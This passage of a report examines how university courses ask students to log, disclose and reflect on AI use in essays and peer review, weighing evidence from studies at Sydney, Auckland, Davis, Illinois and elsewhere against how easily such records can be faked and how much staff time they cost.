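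The 84% covers only the prompts that students chose to submit. Of 145 students, 40 declared that they never used AI. The number of prompts fell from 187 in the fourth week to between 58 and 75 a week from the eighth week on. Only 27 students handed in a journal in at least half of the weeks, and they wrote 608 of the 962 prompts. Students may have used AI less as the semester went on, or they may have grown tired of recording it, and declaring no use was the quickest way to meet the requirement.

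The Sydney course had no comparison group, so it also can't show whether keeping journals made students more careful. Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, provide some evidence on how much a recorded decision reveals. They built a chatbot for 44 students, mostly master's students, working on course projects at two US universities. After a suggestion, the student had to choose "Accept" or "Adapt" and justify the choice in writing.

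Students who adapted suggestions did not score significantly better at evaluating information than those who accepted them (1.61 compared with 1.44, p = .649). Lee and Yu conclude that the quality of someone's judgement depends on their reasons, not their decision. Students' reasons ranged from "I found the responses to be appropriate and helpful" to an account of checking a suggestion against the course content. The conclusion is sensible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The chatbot had no "Reject" button. The published standard errors also imply that only 16 students accepted suggestions and 28 adapted them, so the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations.

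### Comparing a draft with the final version

A log is easier to judge if the teacher can also see what the student wrote before using AI. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (Shakil, Denny and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-year computing course at the University of Auckland that did this for two short ethics essays. In 2024 and 2025, students could use AI as they liked if they disclosed it. In 2026, they first had to write a complete draft alone and confirm that it covered at least two interested parties and a counterargument. They could then ask an AI to refine the draft, and were told to reject any suggestion that changed their argument.

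Students handed in the draft, the final essay, a disclosure form and a reflection of 100 to 200 words on what the AI had contributed. The draft earned no marks, but a student who left out the draft or the form got zero for the essay. Markers could therefore see all the changes side by side.

| | 2025, AI optional | 2026, draft first |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for the first essay | 64% | 93% |
| AI users who wanted help with grammar, style and form | 61% | 91% |
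| AI users who wanted help with brainstorming | 47% | 15% |

A teacher worried that AI displaces students' own ideas would welcome the fall in brainstorming with AI. But more students used AI overall, because the new procedure expected them to, so the share of the whole class that brainstormed with it fell less sharply, from about 30% to 14%. The essay topic also changed between the two years, and students who know the rules may report the uses that the rules allow.

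Shakil and colleagues found no sign that AI use improved the essays. In 2026, after adjusting for first-essay scores, AI users scored 0.35 points higher than non-users on the second essay, which was marked out of 16 (confidence interval −0.32 to 1.02). The result is inconclusive because only about two dozen students did not use AI, and the average score was already above 14, which left little room for improvement.

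Markers judged that most students had engaged critically with the AI's suggestions. They accepted a student's description of what they had rejected or changed as evidence, and the reflection asked students how they had used AI. Nobody assessed the 2024 and 2025 essays for critical engagement, so the new procedure may have led students to think more critically or only to write more about doing so.

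The same arrangement would also work for peer review, since a teacher could compare Lena's own comments on the bike-lane essay with the review she finished with AI help.

### Reviews from classmates and from an AI

Some writing courses give AI to the student who wrote a draft but not to the student reviewing it. At the University of California, Davis, this method is called Peer and AI Review + Reflection. In *GIFT-AI*, MacArthur, Minnillo and colleagues (2025) describe its use in a business writing course.

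Students begin by reading about AI and discussing it. For each major assignment, they write a full draft, which two or three classmates review against the teacher's criteria. Each student then asks a chatbot for feedback on the same draft, using the same criteria. The student writes a reflection comparing the two sets of comments, decides which advice to take, and plans a revision. After revising, the student writes a second reflection on what made a difference. The teacher can read the draft, both reflections and the revised version.

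The report on the course covers 34 students and their first assignment, an application for a job or a degree. Students found the AI useful but sometimes too general, and thought their classmates knew more about the situation. One wrote that classmates had read the application from the employer's perspective, while ChatGPT mostly matched the text to the job listing. Another rejected advice that would have turned the writing into "ChatGPT's voice rather than my own".

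Ten courses with 654 students had already used the method. Afterwards, 57.6% preferred feedback from both classmates and AI, 35.7% preferred classmates alone and 6.7% preferred AI alone. About a quarter of 131 sampled reflections expressed doubts about the AI's feedback or pointed out mistakes in it, which MacArthur and colleagues see as a sign of growing AI literacy. The other three-quarters are hard to interpret, because their writers may have received accurate feedback or may have missed the errors.

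The study has no comparison group, although 10 of the 46 enrolled students had opted out of the AI part and got only peer review. Comparing their revisions with the other students' would have been informative, but only roughly, because students chose their own group.

The reflections also didn't stop students from relying on AI elsewhere. One student, Haoyu, used it to summarise his work experience in his first assignment, and the summary was vague and bland. MacArthur, who taught the course, noticed this and invited him to office hours. Haoyu admitted he had assumed the AI sounded better than he did, and he rewrote the assignment for a new grade. A teacher can follow up like this in a class of 25, but it would be much harder in a class of 500.

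The eight-week graduate course mentioned earlier, in which students got AI feedback before their classmates' reviews, was at the University of Illinois. *Writing With Machines and Peers* reports that 12 students wrote a 3,500-word paper, and ten agreed to take part in the research. An AI reviewer scored each draft against the criteria, explained the scores and answered questions. In the next round, students got an average of 41 comments each from classmates and discussed them in small groups. They wrote a reflection after each round. Because the AI reviewer was part of the course platform, the researchers could read students' chats with it.

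Of the ten students, three sent the AI no messages, four sent one to five, and three sent 14 to 17. Counting messages would not have shown a teacher how differently the last three used the AI. Ethan questioned its advice, asked whether a personal paragraph would harm his academic tone, and refused to add more theories. Morgan sent 12 of her 14 messages in her last session, mostly asking for simpler explanations or for the one thing that would raise a score, and made no important changes afterwards.

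Students also seemed to use the AI's scores to decide when to stop revising. Emma received the top rating on every criterion except communication, so most of the advice she took was about grammar. Classmates' comments sometimes led to more substantial changes. Morgan did little when the AI pointed out gaps in her theory section, but she added the missing theories after a classmate named them.

The course had ten students and no comparison group, so it can't show that the combination works better than peer review alone. It also can't show which order is better, because Davis and Illinois differed in nearly everything else. Neither study measured the quality of students' peer reviews or whether students became better reviewers. Both methods assign the reviewing to students, but neither would stop a student from asking a chatbot to write the comments for a classmate.

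### Rules for using AI to write a peer review

General course rules on AI usually cover students' own assignments. Peer review also raises the questions of whether reviewers must disclose AI help, and to whom, and whether they may give a classmate's unpublished draft to an AI company.

In *Is Peer Response Still Relevant in the Era of Generative AI Feedback?*, a post from the University of Minnesota's writing programme, Emery and Wood recommend that teachers explain to students what classmates can offer that a chatbot can't, such as shared experience of the course. They hope this will discourage students from handing their reviews over to AI. They also suggest having students write a revision plan or summarise the feedback they received. The post sets no rules on disclosure or on uploading a classmate's draft, so teachers decide those themselves.

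Emery and Wood mention MIT research in which students who believed that feedback came from a person spent longer revising and made deeper changes than students who believed it came from an AI. If the same is true of classmates' reviews, a label reading "written with AI help" could make the student receiving a good comment take it less seriously. Disclosing the AI help only to the teacher would avoid this, but then the student wouldn't know to check the comment more carefully.

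The University of New Mexico's *AI Use Notes*, teaching guidance on disclosure in general, recommends that students write a short note on how they used AI. Because students may write something as vague as "I used ChatGPT to help me", it suggests asking for specific actions, such as what they accepted or rejected. It also warns against requiring a note for every small use, which would turn the notes into busywork.

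The Davis method addresses the question about uploading by having authors submit their own drafts to the chatbot, with privacy settings on, and letting anyone opt out. More than a fifth of the class did. Their reasons aren't recorded, but some of them might well object if a classmate pasted their draft into ChatGPT without asking. A course that lets reviewers use AI could ask authors for permission first or supply a university-approved tool.

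Students can also be confused by rules that differ from course to course. An instructor at Bowdoin College in the US allowed AI only in certain ways and at certain times, and required students to share their chats and complete a section on AI use. In *More on AI in the Writing Classroom (Fall 2025 Experiment)*, the instructor reports that the few students who used AI kept forgetting the rules. They were taking several courses, each with its own policy, and didn't seem to be evading the rules.

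### Fake records and staff time

Teachers are reluctant to grade students on records that an AI can invent. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing instructors, describes participants who valued logs, reflections and disclosure statements but would not base grades on them. Some students leave out certain uses of AI or declare none to avoid the paperwork. An AI can also write a believable account of work that never took place. One instructor asked for video reflections and found that students used AI to write the scripts. Nobody at the workshop could name a kind of record that AI can't produce.

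If Omar pastes a complete AI review of the bike-lane essay into his assignment, he can also ask the chatbot for a log with six accepted suggestions, two rejected ones and a thoughtful reason for each. His log may look better than that of Lena, who did read to the last page and wrote "checked, it's not there".

Marking students' records of their AI use gives them a reason to keep the records, but also a reason to embellish them. In the semester-long course described in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), weekly assignments count for 60% of the grade, and students lose credit if their record of prompts, outputs and checks is incomplete. At Birmingham City University in the UK, an AI diary forms part of the assessment in a journalism module, according to Online Journalism Blog's *This is what happened when I asked journalism students* (2025). Students there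 paste in their AI conversations and add notes on issues such as bias and accuracy. Sydney left its journals unmarked, which removed the reason to embellish them, but students submitted fewer and fewer prompts.

An instructor's account published by Queen's University in Canada suggests that reflective assignments can fail to limit reliance on AI. In a negotiation course, 40 students, half of them in their second or third year of law school, wrote a final journal about their mistakes and decisions in a series of simulations. The course did not restrict AI, and some journals were so polished that the instructor came to suspect heavy reliance on it. The instructor still values the assignment but would probably replace part of it with short reflections written in class or discussed aloud. The account does not include a count of the journals affected.

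| Practice | Comparison with a control group | How easily students could fake it | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance questionnaire | Does not apply, since it only measures | Very easily, by choosing flattering answers | Minutes for a whole class |
| AI Journal, Sydney | None | Easily, since students fill it in themselves | High without software; staff built their own to sort the entries |
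| Draft before AI, Auckland | Earlier classes only, with other topics and marking | Easily, if AI writes the draft too | High; nine markers for 425 students |
| Peer and AI review, Davis | None | Reflections easily; office-hour conversations much less so | Two reflections per student for each assignment |
| AI reviewer and peers, Illinois | None | Chats on the course platform are hard to fake, but students can use another tool | Manageable for 12 students |
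| Reflection in class or aloud, Queen's | Not yet tried | With difficulty | Class time, or a few minutes per student |

None of these practices has evidence as strong as that for written justification, which comes from the Cornell experiment, where students were randomly assigned to groups. A course could gather stronger evidence without much trouble by having half the class keep a log in the first half of the term and the other half in the second, and asking everyone to review the same short essay in class without AI at the midpoint.

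Talking to students is probably the hardest check to fake, and a teacher needn't talk to all of them. At Sydney, staff could use a journal as the starting point for oral questions when a student's account didn't match the submitted work. In a class of 145, talking to everyone for five minutes each would take about 12 hours, but talking to a randomly chosen fifth would take less than two and a half. If students don't know who will be chosen, they all have a reason to prepare. The teacher could pick one comment from a review and ask how the student found the problem. Lena can explain that she looked for figures on other streets and didn't find any, while Omar would have to work out an answer on the spot.
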